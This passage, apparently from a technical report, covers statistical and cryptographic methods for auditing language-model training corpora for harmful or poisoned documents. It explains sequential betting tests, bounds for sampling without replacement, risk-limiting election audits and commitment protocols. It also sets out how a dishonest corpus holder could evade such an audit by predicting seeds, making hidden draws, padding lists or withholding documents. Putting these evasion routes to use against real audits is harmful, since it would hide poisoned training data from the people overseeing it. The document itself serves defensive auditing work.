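Waudby-Smith and Ramdas's earlier paper, with the urn of 1,000 balls, obtains a confidence sequence from Bayesian statistics. The auditor chooses a prior, which gives every possible K some probability before the audit. After each label, Bayes' rule turns it into a posterior. For each K, the auditor then calculates

R_t(K) = prior probability of K / posterior probability of K

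and rules out K when this ratio reaches 1/alpha. At the 5% level, K goes once the labels have made it 20 times less probable than it was at the start.

By Bayes' rule, the ratio is also the probability of the observed labels averaged over the prior, divided by their probability under K. To find the expected next ratio if K is true, we multiply each possible next ratio by the probability under K of the label that leads to it, and add the results. Each label's probability cancels the same factor in the denominator, which leaves the probability of the past labels under K. The numerators are the prior-averaged probabilities of the past labels followed by a hit and of the past labels followed by a clean document. These add up to the prior-averaged probability of the past labels alone, so the expected next ratio equals the present one, which is why the ratio is a test martingale.

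The argument works for any prior that the auditor fixes before seeing the labels and that gives the true K positive probability. The prior doesn't have to reflect anyone's beliefs, because a bad prior only makes the confidence sequence wider.

The usual choice is the beta-binomial prior, which has two settings, a and b. They act like a harmful and b clean documents that the auditor has already seen. With a = b = 1, every K from 0 to N is equally likely. The probability that this prior gives to the next hit is

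(a + hits so far) / (a + b + draws so far)

This is ALPHA's estimate without the safeguard, so for any K0, the prior-posterior ratio is the wealth of a gambler who uses that estimate to set the stake. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas later proved that every test martingale for the average of bounded numbers is a betting process of this kind, so the methods differ only in how they choose the stakes.

The choice of prior matters a great deal when harmful documents are rare. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas recommend the uniform prior when the user has no idea how many documents are harmful. The probability of n clean documents, averaged over this prior, is 1/(n + 1), so the auditor can rule out K only once the probability of n clean documents under K falls to alpha/(n + 1). For a limit of 0.1%, that takes about 12,400 clean documents, four times as many as the all-in bet needs, because the uniform prior puts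 most of its weight on the possibility that a large part of the corpus is harmful.

With a prior of a = 1 and b = 5,000, which has an average rate of 0.02%, the audit needs only 3,528 documents if all are clean, or about 6,200 if there is one hit. That is fewer than the 80% stake needs for a clean sample, and slightly more than it needs after one hit. The paper also reports that an overconfident prior does relatively little harm if it turns out to be wrong, so a corpus auditor with some evidence of a low rate should choose a prior like this one over the uniform.

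Their urn examples show how much luck affects the stopping time. In one run with 650 green and 350 red balls, the method took 61 draws to establish that green was in the majority. In a simulated opinion poll with the same 650–350 split, it took 123 calls.

### Severity scores and the width of the bounds

The prior-posterior method needs labels from a fixed set of categories. If the reader instead scores each document's severity between 0 and 1, the auditor can use Waudby-Smith and Ramdas's extensions of Hoeffding's and Bernstein's inequalities, which hold at all times.

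In a large corpus, the Hoeffding version says that the average severity is at most

sample average + lambda/8 + ln(1/alpha) / (lambda × t)

after t documents, for a constant lambda that the auditor chooses beforehand. Each lambda makes the bound tightest, relative to the fixed-sample one, at a particular sample size. If the auditor tunes it to 3,000 documents, the margin at that point is 2.2 percentage points, the same as Hoeffding's. At 12,000 documents it is 1.4 points, compared with 1.1 for a fixed sample of that size. The auditor can also lower lambda gradually, to spread the precision over the audit.

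The full formula for sampling without replacement has a larger denominator, which tightens the bound as the number of unread documents falls. The gain is negligible if the auditor reads no more than about the square root of N documents, which is 62,000 for the Olmo 3 mix.

The empirical Bernstein version replaces the worst-case variance with a running measure of how far each score is from the average of the earlier ones. After 3,000 documents that all score zero, and with lambda capped at the suggested value of one half, it gives a limit of about 0.2%. This is less than a third of the 0.68% that Bardenet and Maillard's fixed-sample version gave for the same data, even though the newer bound holds at every sample size.

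In Waudby-Smith and Ramdas's simulations, the Bernstein version was narrower when the numbers varied little, and Hoeffding's was slightly narrower when they varied a lot. Their later paper compared both with betting intervals, which matched them in some cases and were far narrower in others. The gains were clearest for data with low variance and a lopsided distribution.

Corpus labels are an extreme case of such data, with thousands of zeros and an occasional one, so these results favour betting. Betting also works with severity scores, since the wealth formula accepts any X_t between 0 and 1. A document with a score of 0.3 reduces the auditor's wealth much less than one with a score of 1. The Hoeffding and Bernstein versions are still easier to compute, since they have explicit formulas, whereas a betting bound requires a search over possible averages.

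### The same method in elections

Election officials have used sequential audits for years. They draw paper ballots at random and read them until the evidence for the announced winner is strong enough. If it never is, they count every ballot. Karov and Naor (2023), in *New Algorithms and Applications for Risk-Limiting Audits*, define an audit as risk-limiting if it approves a wrong winner with probability at most alpha, a limit set beforehand. By 2023, according to Ek and colleagues, about 15 US states required or authorised such audits.

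Election audits pose almost the same statistical problem. Suppose Alice reportedly beat Bob. The auditor scores each ballot for Alice as 1, each ballot for Bob as 0 and each invalid ballot as 1/2, and Alice won if the average over all ballots is above 1/2. A corpus auditor checks whether the average label is below a limit. Both auditors sample from a finite list without replacement.

*RiLACS* (Waudby-Smith, Stark and Ramdas, 2021) traces the use of tests that stay valid at all times to about 2009. Harold Kaplan proposed one that spreads the money evenly over all stakes, as Hendriks also recommends. Its exact calculation becomes slow after many ballots, so *RiLACS* approximates it with a limited number of stakes and gives more money to those that suit close elections.

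The paper also sets a stake from the reported vote totals, which play the same role as the guess of 0.02%. In simulated elections with 2,750 votes for Alice and 2,250 for Bob, this stake and an older method called BRAVO did best when there were no invalid ballots. With many invalid ballots, this stake needed far fewer ballots than BRAVO. Large errors in the reported totals made the audits longer, especially in close races. A corpus has no official tally, but the supplier's own estimate could be used instead, since a false one would not raise the error level.

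*RiLACS* certifies a claim as soon as every value left in the confidence set C_t satisfies it. For a corpus, the claim might be "K is at most 3.87 million". If the claim is false, a set whose values all satisfy it must exclude the true K. The probability that a confidence sequence ever excludes the true K is at most alpha, so the probability of a false certificate is also at most alpha.

Waudby-Smith and colleagues illustrate this with the 2019 Canadian election in Waterloo, Ontario, where the Liberals received 31,085 of 63,708 votes. Their program compared the Liberals with each of six opponents and confirmed the win after about 160 ballots.

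The program did not have to divide alpha among the six comparisons, because it confirmed the result only when all six had passed. If one of the claims is false, the chance that all six pass is at most the chance that the false one passes. A corpus auditor could likewise set limits of 2% for explicit pages and 0.1% for weapons instructions, and test each at the full 5% error rate, if a single certificate requires both tests to pass. An auditor who wants to certify each limit separately and keep the chance of any mistake to 5% has to divide the 5% between them.

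Election officials can stop sampling at any point and count all the ballots, which settles the result without increasing the risk of confirming a wrong one. Corpus auditors lack this fallback because nobody can read 3.87 billion documents, so an auditor who runs out of money stops without a certificate.

The auditor can still draw a conclusion from low wealth. Hendriks shows that, for independent draws, one divided by the wealth of the 80% bet is a test supermartingale for the hypothesis that the true rate is at most 0.02%. If wealth ever falls to 0.05, the auditor can reject that hypothesis at the 5% level. Three hits within about the first 2,290 documents are enough for this. The auditor can then tell a supplier who promised 0.02% that the true rate is higher, though it may still be under 0.1%.

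## Where bounds for independent draws fail without replacement

The betting method recalculates the chance of a hit, m_t, before every draw. Many textbook bounds omit this step because they assume independent draws, in which each document has the same chance p of being harmful regardless of earlier draws. When documents are drawn without replacement, such a bound may remain valid or be certain to give a wrong answer, depending on whether the auditor fixes the number of draws in advance and whether the bets respond to the results.

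### A fixed number of draws

Hoeffding proved in 1963 that his bound for independent draws also works without replacement. His proof relies on a more general theorem. Let S be the number of hits in n draws without replacement, and T the number in n draws with replacement from the same corpus. Then for every convex function f (one that curves upward or is straight),

E[f(S)] ≤ E[f(T)]

where E is the average over all possible samples. S and T have the same mean, and the theorem makes precise the idea that S is less spread out. If a corpus has two documents and one is harmful, two draws without replacement always give one hit. Two draws with replacement give zero, one or two hits with probabilities of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4.

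Han (2024), in *An Introduction to Permutation Processes*, calls Hoeffding's own proof "hard to digest" and gives a shorter one. We draw documents with replacement for as long as necessary and keep a second list that leaves out the repeats. The second list is a sample without replacement, and the first n draws all come from its first n documents. Given the set of those n documents, each draw is equally likely, by symmetry, to be any of them, so the expected number of hits in the n draws is exactly S, the number of hits among the n documents. The actual number of hits in the draws, T, is therefore S plus noise that averages zero, and adding such noise never lowers the average of a convex function. Luh and Pippenger (2011), in *Martingale Couplings and Bounds on the Tails of Probability Distributions*, build the same pair of samples from two urns.

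An auditor worries about samples with too few hits. For any u > 0,

P(S ≤ s) ≤ e^(us) × E[e^(−uS)]

The function e^(−uS) is convex in S, so by the theorem the auditor can replace E[e^(−uS)] with E[e^(−uT)]. The rest of the proof for independent draws is unchanged and gives the same bound.

Seldin (2026) points out in *Machine Learning The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* that the theorem has to be used inside the proof, as it is here, because it does not apply directly to the finished inequality. The probability of s hits or fewer is the average of a step function, which is not convex, so exact probabilities do not always carry over to draws without replacement. In the two-document corpus, the probability of at most one hit in two draws is 3/4 with replacement but 1 without.

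The zero-hit rule still holds without replacement because the function max(0, 1 − S) is convex. This function equals 1 for a clean sample and 0 for any other.

Han also gives the exact variance of the sample fraction, which is (N − n)/(N − 1) times the variance with replacement. For 9,000 draws from 10,000 documents, that factor is about a tenth. Seldin explains that once the sample average strays from the true one, the remaining documents apply "extra force" to bring it back. This makes a sample of fixed size more accurate, and it also makes the next document partly predictable, which a gambler can exploit.

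### Two documents and an early stop

Suppose an auditor tests the true hypothesis that one of the two documents is harmful, using a price of 1/2 for every draw. The auditor bets on harmful documents with a constant bet of 1, so each draw multiplies wealth by

1 + (X − 1/2)

The auditor's wealth is multiplied by 1.5 for a hit and by 0.5 for a clean document. An auditor who always reads both documents gets one of each, in some order, and finishes with 0.75. This is consistent with Hoeffding's theorem. With a constant bet and yes-or-no labels, wealth after n draws is an exponential function of the number of hits, so the theorem implies that average wealth is at most 1 for any n fixed in advance.

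Now let the auditor stop if the first document is a hit and read on otherwise. Half the time, the auditor stops with 1.5. The other half, wealth falls to 0.5, the second document is certain to be a hit, and wealth rises to 0.75. The expected final wealth is

(1.5 + 0.75)/2 = 1.125

A test martingale that starts at 1 cannot have an expected value above 1 under any stopping rule, so this wealth is not a test martingale. If the auditor put the first document back, the second draw would be a fair coin flip, and expected wealth would be exactly 1. The example also works for an auditor who bets on clean documents and stops if the first is clean.

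A smaller bet would not help. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas prove that if wealth calculated with a constant mean is a test martingale for even one nonzero constant bet, then every draw has that mean given the earlier draws, and the wealth is a test martingale for every permitted betting strategy. Without replacement, each draw still has an overall chance p of being a hit, but its chance given the earlier results differs from p.

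The proof of Ville's inequality doesn't apply in this example, but the inequality still holds. Wealth reaches 1.5 with probability 1/2, below the inequality's limit of 1/1.5, or 2/3. An auditor has to vary the bets to violate the inequality by a large margin.

### A bettor who cannot lose

Suppose exactly half of a corpus is harmful, and a bettor can bet on either kind of document at even odds before each draw. With h harmful and c clean documents left, the bettor bets on whichever kind is more common and stakes the fraction |h − c|/(h + c) of current wealth. Drawing a harmful document then multiplies wealth by 2h/(h + c), and drawing a clean one multiplies it by 2c/(h + c).

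A bettor starts with wealth 1 and bets at even odds on each draw from four documents, two of them harmful. Harmful and clean documents are equally common at first, so the bettor stakes nothing on the first draw. If that document is harmful, one harmful and two clean ones remain, and the bettor stakes a third of the wealth on clean. If the second document is also harmful, wealth falls to 2/3, but the last two must be clean, and staking everything on each raises it to 8/3. If the second document is clean instead, wealth rises to 4/3. One of each kind then remains, so the bettor stakes nothing on the third draw and everything on the last, whose kind is now certain, and again finishes with 8/3.

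The result is the same for every order, as multiplying all the factors shows. The factor of 2 appears N times. The values of h in the numerators run from N/2 down to 1, and so do the values of c. The denominators run from N down to 1. Final wealth is therefore

2^N × (N/2)! × (N/2)! / N! = 2^N / C(N, N/2)

The textbook *Elements of Information Theory* by Cover and Thomas presents this as a card game with 26 red and 26 black cards, and SmartData Collective's *Information Theory Betting* reproduces it. For 52 cards, the formula gives 9.08, so a bettor who starts with one unit is certain to gain 8.08.

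For large N, the final wealth is close to √(πN/2), so it grows without limit. It first passes 20 at N = 256, where it is 20.07. If half of 256 documents are harmful, an auditor who uses this strategy to test that hypothesis will reject it at the 5% level every time, even though it is true.

The strategy bets in both directions, but a certificate requires bets on clean documents only. An auditor limited to those bets could place no bet whenever harmful documents are in the majority. The two-way bettor's final wealth is the product of the returns on clean documents and on harmful ones. If the product is 400, at least one of the two returns is 20 or more, and by symmetry the return on clean documents is that high at least half the time. The product reaches 400 for a corpus of about 102,000 documents. If exactly half the documents in such a corpus are harmful, an audit with a nominal error level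 of 5% would, at least 50% of the time, falsely certify that fewer than half are harmful.

Corpora with few harmful documents have the same weakness. If payoffs are still set as though every draw were harmful with probability p, the bettor can choose stakes so that a harmful document multiplies wealth by the true chance of drawing one divided by p, and a clean document multiplies it by the true chance of drawing one divided by 1 − p. After all N documents, wealth is one divided by the probability of exactly K harmful documents in N independent draws. For 10,000 documents of which 100 are harmful, wealth ends at about 25.

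### Updating the price

The bettor profits because the price stays at p while the true chance of a hit changes. The betting method avoids this by setting the price to m_t, which changes with the true chance when the corpus has exactly K0 harmful documents. No stopping rule or betting strategy can then raise expected wealth above 1.

In the two-document corpus, the price of the second draw becomes 0 after a hit and 1 after a clean document. This price equals the draw's result, so the second draw doesn't change wealth. Expected wealth is (1.5 + 0.5)/2 = 1, whether or not the auditor stops early. In the card game, the bettor's only advantage was knowing how many cards of each colour remained. The updated price accounts for those counts, so the strategy stakes nothing and finishes with one unit.

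### How far the chance of a hit drifts

After t draws, the difference between the true chance of a hit and p is

(p − hits/t) × t/(N − t)

The first factor is the difference between the fraction of harmful or poisoned documents in the corpus and the fraction in the sample so far. The second is the number of documents read divided by the number left.

Suppose an auditor has read 3,000 clean documents from a corpus of 500 million, of which 0.1% are harmful. The second factor is 0.000006, so the chance that the next document is harmful has risen from 0.1% to 0.1000006%, which has a negligible effect on the audit.

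A simple argument limits the damage from every possible betting strategy and stopping rule. If draws with replacement happen to contain no repeats, they are a sample without replacement. The probability of a false certificate with replacement is therefore at least the probability without replacement times the probability of no repeats. It follows that

error without replacement ≤ error with replacement / P(no repeats)

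For 3,000 draws from 500 million documents, the probability of a repeat is about 0.9%, so an error level of 5% rises to 5.05% at most. For 10,000 draws, the limit is about 5.5%. To use a bound for independent draws, an auditor can also make the draws independent by putting each document back and reusing its label if it comes up again.

The card-game strategy also makes most of its gains near the end of the audit. In a large corpus where half the documents are harmful, a bettor with a fraction r of the documents still unread has at most about 1/√r units. That is 1.4 units after reading half the corpus and 10 after reading 99% of it. To reach 20 units, the bettor must read all but 1/400 of the documents.

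The drift matters when an auditor reads almost all of a small source. Suppose 100 of a source's 10,000 documents are harmful, and the auditor has found 99 of them in the first 9,000. One harmful document remains among the last 1,000, so the chance that the next document is harmful has fallen from 1% to 0.1%. An auditor who keeps betting on clean documents at odds that would be fair for a 1% chance now makes money on average, even though the claim that fewer than 1% of the source's documents are harmful is false.

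This error can lead an auditor to certify a claim that the documents already read disprove. Suppose an auditor wants to certify that a source of 1,000 documents contains fewer than ten harmful ones. The auditor bets nothing until finding the tenth harmful document, after 600 reads, and then stakes everything on each of the other 400 being clean. If the source holds exactly ten harmful documents, all 400 are clean. If the bets assume a constant 1% chance that each document is harmful, wealth grows to 0.99^(−400), or about 56, and the auditor certifies that there are fewer than ten harmful documents after finding ten. If the chance is updated after each read, m_t is zero after the tenth harmful document, and the audit ends without a certificate.

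The drift is harmless if the sample has been cleaner than the corpus. The remaining documents are then dirtier than the constant price implies, so bets on clean documents lose money on average, and the only effect is a longer audit. Continuing to bet at the old price is dangerous when the sample has contained more hits than expected. Updating the price takes one subtraction and one division per document, so there is no good reason to keep it constant.

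### Does a malicious corpus invalidate the bounds?

An attacker's deliberate choice of poisoned documents doesn't invalidate these bounds, because the randomness they rely on comes from how the auditor samples the corpus. It is a problem for statistical methods that assume the documents themselves are random draws from a distribution.

Han distinguishes model-based inference from design-based inference. Model-based inference treats the data as independent draws from an unknown distribution. For a corpus, every document would be the output of some random process, such as a web that produces harmful pages at a fixed rate. Han shows that if this were true, a random sample from the corpus would also consist of independent draws from that process. A constant price would then be correct, but the bound would apply to the rate of the process rather than the fraction of harmful documents in this particular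 corpus. If an attacker uploads 10,000 variants of one document, the documents are not independent draws, and the bound is no longer valid.

In design-based inference, the corpus is fixed and all the randomness comes from the draw. The 5% limit on the chance of error holds for every fixed list of documents, including one chosen by an attacker, so it also holds on average when the attacker chooses the list at random. If the attacker must fix the list before a uniform, unpredictable draw, the best option is to include slightly more harmful documents than the audit allows and hope that the corpus passes anyway, which has at most a 5% chance of happening.

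### What an adversary can attack

An adversary therefore has to break one of the audit's assumptions, most obviously that the order is random. If the auditor reads a file from the beginning, the supplier can put the clean documents first. A careless sampling method can be nearly as bad. Suppose a corpus of a million pages comes from 999 websites with 100 pages each and one with 900,100. If the auditor picks a website at random and then a page from it, only one draw in 1,000 comes from the largest site. If the supplier filled that site with harmful pages, about 90% of the corpus would be harmful, but the audit would find about 0.1%. A supplier who can predict or influence the draw could keep harmful documents out of the sample.

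The population also has to stay fixed. A supplier who removes harmful documents during the audit and restores them afterwards will get a clean result, even though the model may train on those documents. If an honest supplier keeps adding newly crawled pages, the certificate will not cover them, because it applies only to the list that the auditor sampled.

The bound assumes that every label is correct. If an attacker writes harmful documents that the reader mistakes for harmless ones, the bound still holds, but only for the number of documents the reader would label harmful.

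The auditor must know N. The most serious error is to draw from a list (the sampling frame) that omits part of the corpus. Suppose the auditor certifies that at most 0.1% of the 3.87 billion documents in the Olmo 3 mix are harmful, but the supplier has withheld additional documents equal to 1% of that number. All of the withheld documents could be harmful, so the worst case for the whole corpus is about 1.1%, or eleven times the certified limit.

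Exaggerating N weakens the price correction. Suppose a supplier says that a source has 10,000 documents when it has 5,000, of which 50 are harmful. An auditor with a limit of 1% sets K0 to 100. After 4,000 reads and 45 hits, the auditor calculates a price of 55/6,000, or 0.92%. The true chance of a hit is 5/1,000, or 0.5%, so bets on clean documents are once again too profitable. As the stated N goes to infinity, the correction disappears. In a corpus of billions, a modest error in N hardly affects the bound on the fraction p, but it changes the bound on the count K in proportion.

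Some auditors assume that the sample fraction follows a normal distribution. The usual one-sided 95% limit is then

h/n + 1.645 × √((h/n)(1 − h/n)/n)

With no hits, this limit is zero, so a single clean document would be enough to certify the whole corpus as clean. If the true fraction is 0.1% and the auditor reads 2,995 documents, the limit is below the true fraction whenever there are zero or one hits, which happens 20% of the time, four times the stated error level. For 250 poisoned documents in the Olmo 3 mix, the same audit would wrongly give a limit of zero 99.98% of the time.

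The normal approximation can be unreliable when few hits are expected, even if the corpus is large. Han's central limit theorem for random permutations, which justifies the approximation for sampling without replacement, requires a measure of irregularity to shrink towards zero. When harmful documents are rare and the sample is a small part of the corpus, that measure is roughly one divided by the square root of the expected number of hits. With three expected hits, it is 0.58, far from zero. An adversary can keep it high by planting few documents. Auditors can avoid this problem by using the exact hypergeometric bound or the betting method, neither of which uses the approximation.

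### An adversary who moves during the audit

The betting theory for independent draws also tolerates an adversary who acts during the audit, but only if the adversary keeps to a mean fixed in advance. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas describe a game between a statistician, an adversary and nature. The adversary first commits to a mean. In every round, the statistician announces the next bets, and the adversary then picks a probability distribution for the next observation, using those bets and all earlier results. Nature checks that the distribution has the promised mean and draws from it.

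The confidence sequence remains valid in this game, even if the adversary knows the statistician's strategy. The adversary can change the distribution as often as it wants, but the expected value of each observation stays the same, so bets against the true mean remain fair.

When severity scores can take any value from 0 to 1, fixing their mean still lets the adversary choose their distribution. A mean of 0.001 could come from one document in 1,000 scoring 1, one in 100 scoring 0.1, or every document scoring 0.001. The adversary can slow the audit by switching between these to make the scores more or less variable. Yes-or-no labels remove this choice, because a label that is either 0 or 1 and has mean p must be 1 with probability p.

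Unlike a malicious corpus supplier, who must finish the corpus before sampling starts, this adversary can react to the draws as they happen. It is otherwise much weaker, because it can never change the mean, while the supplier can choose any content. Even an honest sample drawn without replacement breaks the game's rule that the mean stays fixed, because the chance of drawing a harmful or poisoned document changes after every draw.

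The updated price allows a similar kind of interference in a finite corpus, because it depends only on how many documents are left and how many of those are harmful. During the audit, a supplier could make some unread documents harmful and others harmless without invalidating the bound, as long as the total K stayed the same and the supplier did not know which document would come next.

A real supplier with that much access would have no reason to keep K constant. In the game, nature enforces the mean by checking every distribution before drawing from it. No one does the equivalent check for a corpus auditor, because checking K would mean reading every document. The auditor therefore has to prevent any change to the corpus.

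## Making the draw random when the corpus holder is not trusted

The company or laboratory that holds a corpus controls the files and usually wants to pass the audit. The auditor therefore needs a list of documents that the holder can no longer change, and a way to draw from it that the holder cannot predict or influence. Cryptography provides both easily. It is much harder to show that the list is complete and that the developers trained the model on the listed documents.

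### How a draw stops being uniform

The simplest mistake is to let the holder pick the sample. A dishonest holder will pick clean documents, and an honest one cannot show that the choice was random. Reading the files in order has the same problem if the holder arranged them.

A computer-generated sample can be just as bad. Random-number programs start from a number called a seed, and the same seed always gives the same sequence. If the auditor's published script uses the seed 42, the holder can run it in advance, learn which 2,995 positions the auditor will read, and put clean documents there. The sample will then contain no harmful documents even if they make up 1% of the corpus, whereas an unpredictable sample of that size would miss them all only about once in 12 trillion attempts.

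Large corpora are also split into thousands of files called shards. If the poison is concentrated in one shard, drawing individual documents from the whole corpus is more likely to find it than reading a few random shards in full. Suppose the Olmo 3 mix fills 20,000 equal shards of about 193,500 documents each, and one shard contains all 250 poisoned documents. An auditor who reads 100 random shards in full, more than 19 million documents, has only a 0.5% chance of opening the poisoned shard. Drawing the same number of documents individually at random gives a 71% chance of finding at least one poisoned document.

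Each shard counts as a single draw. At the 5% error level, 100 clean shards show that at most about 3% of shards contain anything harmful, but those shards could be harmful throughout. The 19 million documents therefore support the same limit on p as 100 documents drawn individually. Shuffling the corpus before splitting it would solve this only if the auditor can trust whoever shuffled it. Otherwise, the auditor has to draw document numbers from the whole list and open the shards that contain them, which is about 2,780 different shards for 2,995 draws.

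### Committing first and drawing later

The remedy is to fix the documents before the sample exists. Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff (2026), in *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party*, describe a protocol called NoCherry that does this. The steps are:

1. The holder hashes every document. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any length into 32 bytes, and nobody knows how to find two files with the same result. The holder mixes a secret random string, called a salt, into each hash. Without it, anyone with a copy of a web page could test whether the corpus contains that page.
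2. The holder signs and publishes the list of hashes. This is the commitment.
3. Everyone waits for a randomness beacon, a network of independent operators that jointly publishes a new random value every few seconds.
4. A public formula turns the beacon value and the commitment into a sample. Anyone can repeat the calculation.
5. The holder hands over the selected documents with their salts, and the auditor checks each one against its hash.
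6. The auditor counts every document that the holder refuses or fails to produce as a hit.

The beacon is needed because, if a hash of the commitment determined the sample, the holder could change one salt, compute the new sample, and repeat until the sample was clean, even though each hash is hard to predict. Suppose a list of 100,000 documents contains 200 harmful ones, twice a limit of 0.1%. A sample of 2,995 misses all of them about once in 440 tries. The laptop that Karamuk and colleagues used commits to 100,000 items in a fifth of a second, so it could make that many tries in about a minute and a half.

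The audit has to count refusals as hits, because a holder who could refuse without penalty would refuse to open exactly the harmful documents. This rule also covers hashes that have no document behind them. In a betting audit with an 80% stake, the holder needs about 2,011 extra clean documents to offset each refusal.

NoCherry fixes the sample size in advance, but a sequential audit needs a reading order. The auditor can get one by extending NoCherry's random shuffle to the whole list. The holder then knows which document comes next but can no longer change it. The auditor should publish the betting rule before the beacon value appears. Once it appears, anyone who knows the documents can work out where the hits will fall, so an auditor colluding with the holder could lower the stake just before each one.

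### What NoCherry assumes and what it costs

Three of NoCherry's five assumptions are standard in cryptography: nobody can find two files with the same hash, forge a signature, or distinguish the output of the selection function from random numbers. A fourth is that any operators of the beacon who collude are too few to control or predict its output. NoCherry uses a beacon called drand, which publishes a value every three seconds.

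The holder registers the commitment with several independent servers, each of which signs a receipt stating the arrival time. The fifth assumption is that at least one of the servers the auditor requires reports this time correctly to within a second. If all of them colluded with the holder, they could backdate a commitment that the holder made after seeing the beacon value.

NoCherry offers two ways to select documents. The first draws exactly n of the N documents, so the chance of missing every bad one is the hypergeometric probability of a clean sample. The second selects each document independently with probability s, which catches at least one of K bad ones with probability

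1 − (1 − s)^K

If the auditor opens 10% of the documents, either method has a better than 99% chance of finding at least one bad document when there are fifty, but only a 10% chance when there is one. The two methods can differ on short lists. If half of 100 documents are bad and the selection rate is 1%, the auditor using the first method always opens one document and catches the holder 50% of the time. With the second method, the auditor opens nothing in 37% of audits and catches the holder 39.5% of the time.

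The computing requirements are small. For 100,000 items, signing the commitment takes 85 milliseconds and checking a receipt takes 119 or 239 milliseconds, depending on the selection method. The laptop hashes about 400 megabytes a second. If documents in the Olmo 3 mix average roughly 3 kilobytes, as web pages in K2-V2 do, the laptop could hash all of them in eight or nine hours.

The length of the list is a bigger obstacle. At 67 bytes per item, the commitment for 3.87 billion documents is about 259 gigabytes, and NoCherry's timing rule gives the holder only two to five seconds to get it to every server. The parties could agree on a later beacon value. They could also use a Merkle tree, which Karamuk and colleagues leave to future work. In a Merkle tree, the holder hashes the document hashes in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on until one 32-byte hash remains. Publishing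 that hash commits the holder to the whole list. To open a document, the holder supplies the 32 or so neighbouring hashes on its path to the top, which total about a kilobyte.

### One name for one draw

A holder can still cheat by registering several commitments to the same documents, with different salts, and showing the auditor only the one that gives the sample most favorable to the holder. If a single draw catches the holder with probability P, a holder who makes g hidden draws escapes with probability 1 − P^g. In Karamuk and colleagues' example, the auditor opens 100 of 1,000 documents, ten of which are bad. The holder escapes with probability 0.35 with one draw and 0.88 with five. For an audit with a 5% error level, five hidden draws would raise the chance of a false certificate to about 23%.

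Hidden draws also weaken the threat of punishment. A holder with one bad document, facing a 10% chance of detection, has no financial reason to cheat if the penalty is at least nine times the gain. With five hidden draws, the penalty must be at least 99,999 times the gain.

NoCherry ties each audit to one name, made up of the holder's signing key, a label and a sequence number. The auditor fixes the name and the required servers in advance, and accepts only a commitment with a receipt from every required server. An honest server registers at most one commitment under a name, so one honest server is enough to prevent a second draw.

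The holder sees the sample as soon as the beacon value appears, and could discard a bad one by claiming that a server failed. The auditor therefore asks the servers directly what they registered. If they registered a commitment under the agreed name, it counts as the audit, and the holder must complete that audit or fail it. The rule is harsh on honest holders, who also fail if a server really breaks down. It also doesn't cover commitments under other names or keys. The auditor has to know which keys belong to the holder, which is easier with a few invited institutions than with anonymous suppliers.

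### Documents missing from the list

None of this shows that the committed list, which is the audit's sampling frame, matches the documents used in training. A holder can still leave harmful documents off the list or pad it with clean documents that never reach the training run. Doubling the list's length N with such padding halves the harmful fraction p. Karamuk and colleagues say that evidence about omitted documents has to come from outside the protocol.

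Election auditors have a similar problem with the ballot manifest, which lists the containers and the number of ballots in each. An auditor may look for the 142nd ballot in a box and find only 140. Bañuelos and Stark (2012), in *Limiting Risk by Turning Manifest Phantoms into Evil Zombies*, prove that it is enough to treat each ballot that the auditor draws but cannot find as the worst possible ballot. The auditor needs only an upper limit on the true number of ballots.

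The same method works for a corpus. Suppose the list contains 3.87 billion documents, but the auditor can establish only that the true number is at most 3.871 billion. The auditor draws numbers from 1 to 3.871 billion and counts any number beyond the end of the list as a hit. About 0.026% of draws will be hits for this reason alone. A very clean corpus can still pass a limit of 0.1%, but the audit will take longer. If more than 0.1% of the numbers were beyond the end of the list, the audit would have at most a 5% chance of passing.

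The method is conservative because it treats every document that might be missing as harmful. Each missing document is as likely to be drawn as any listed one, so the certificate covers listed and unlisted documents together. But the auditor needs a credible upper limit on the number of documents. Election officials can get a limit on ballots by counting the signatures of people who voted. A corpus auditor might use records of how much text the training run processed, if the holder can't falsify them. A list longer than the known total suggests ballot-box stuffing in an election and would suggest padding in a corpus. Bañuelos and Stark have no statistical fix for such a list and recommend an investigation.

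Sometimes the number of items in each container is uncertain. *Sublinear Risk-Limiting Audits from Direct Ballot Selection and Statistical Ballot Manifests* (Fuller, Harrison and Russell, 2026) describes an audit for this case. The auditors start with trusted but rough sizes, for instance from weighing the ballots, and use them to rule out gross errors in the sizes that the voting machines report. They then pick containers at random, favoring those with larger reported sizes, and count the ballots in each. If the reported sizes are badly wrong for containers with a share b of the reported ballots, the probability that k such checks all miss the problem is (1 − b)^k. The auditors reserve part of the permitted error for this possibility and use the rest for reading ballots. In the paper's model of a California election with a 3% margin, this makes one common type of audit about 438 times faster,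 because nobody has to count every ballot beforehand.

A corpus audit has less room for such errors than an election audit. Suppose up to 1% of the documents are in shards whose sizes are off by up to 10%, and the other sizes are exact. By Fuller and colleagues' formula, this can change the chance of drawing a harmful document by up to 0.1 percentage points. That error is small compared with an election margin of 3%, but it is as large as a 0.1% limit on harmful documents. A program can count the documents in every shard with little compute, so an auditor with access to the files should do that. The statistical check is more useful when the holder will open only some of the shards.

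### From the committed list to the trained model

Even a complete list may not match the data the developers used for training. Several research groups have tried to address this problem with zero-knowledge proofs, which let a holder prove that a calculation was correct without revealing its private inputs.

*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) describes a system called ZKAudit. The holder first publishes commitments to the training data and the model's weights, along with a proof that training on those data produced those weights. A user can then ask about the data, such as whether they include a particular copyrighted image, and the holder returns the answer with a proof that it is correct.

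They tested ZKAudit on small image classifiers and recommender systems. For one classifier, proving a training step on a single image took between 48 and 328 seconds, depending on the numerical precision, and checking the proof took about 10 milliseconds. A copyright check of 1,020 training images cost $108, or about ten cents per image. At that price, checking every document in the Olmo 3 mix would cost about $400 million, not counting any proof of training. Checking a random sample of 2,995 documents would cost about $300, so sampling would save money even if the holder never showed the auditor any documents.

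Proofs of training cost far more for language models. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, report that proving one step of low-rank fine-tuning, which trains only a small set of added parameters, takes two to four minutes for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. At the same ratio, proving a pretraining run that used $10 million of computing would cost about $10 billion.

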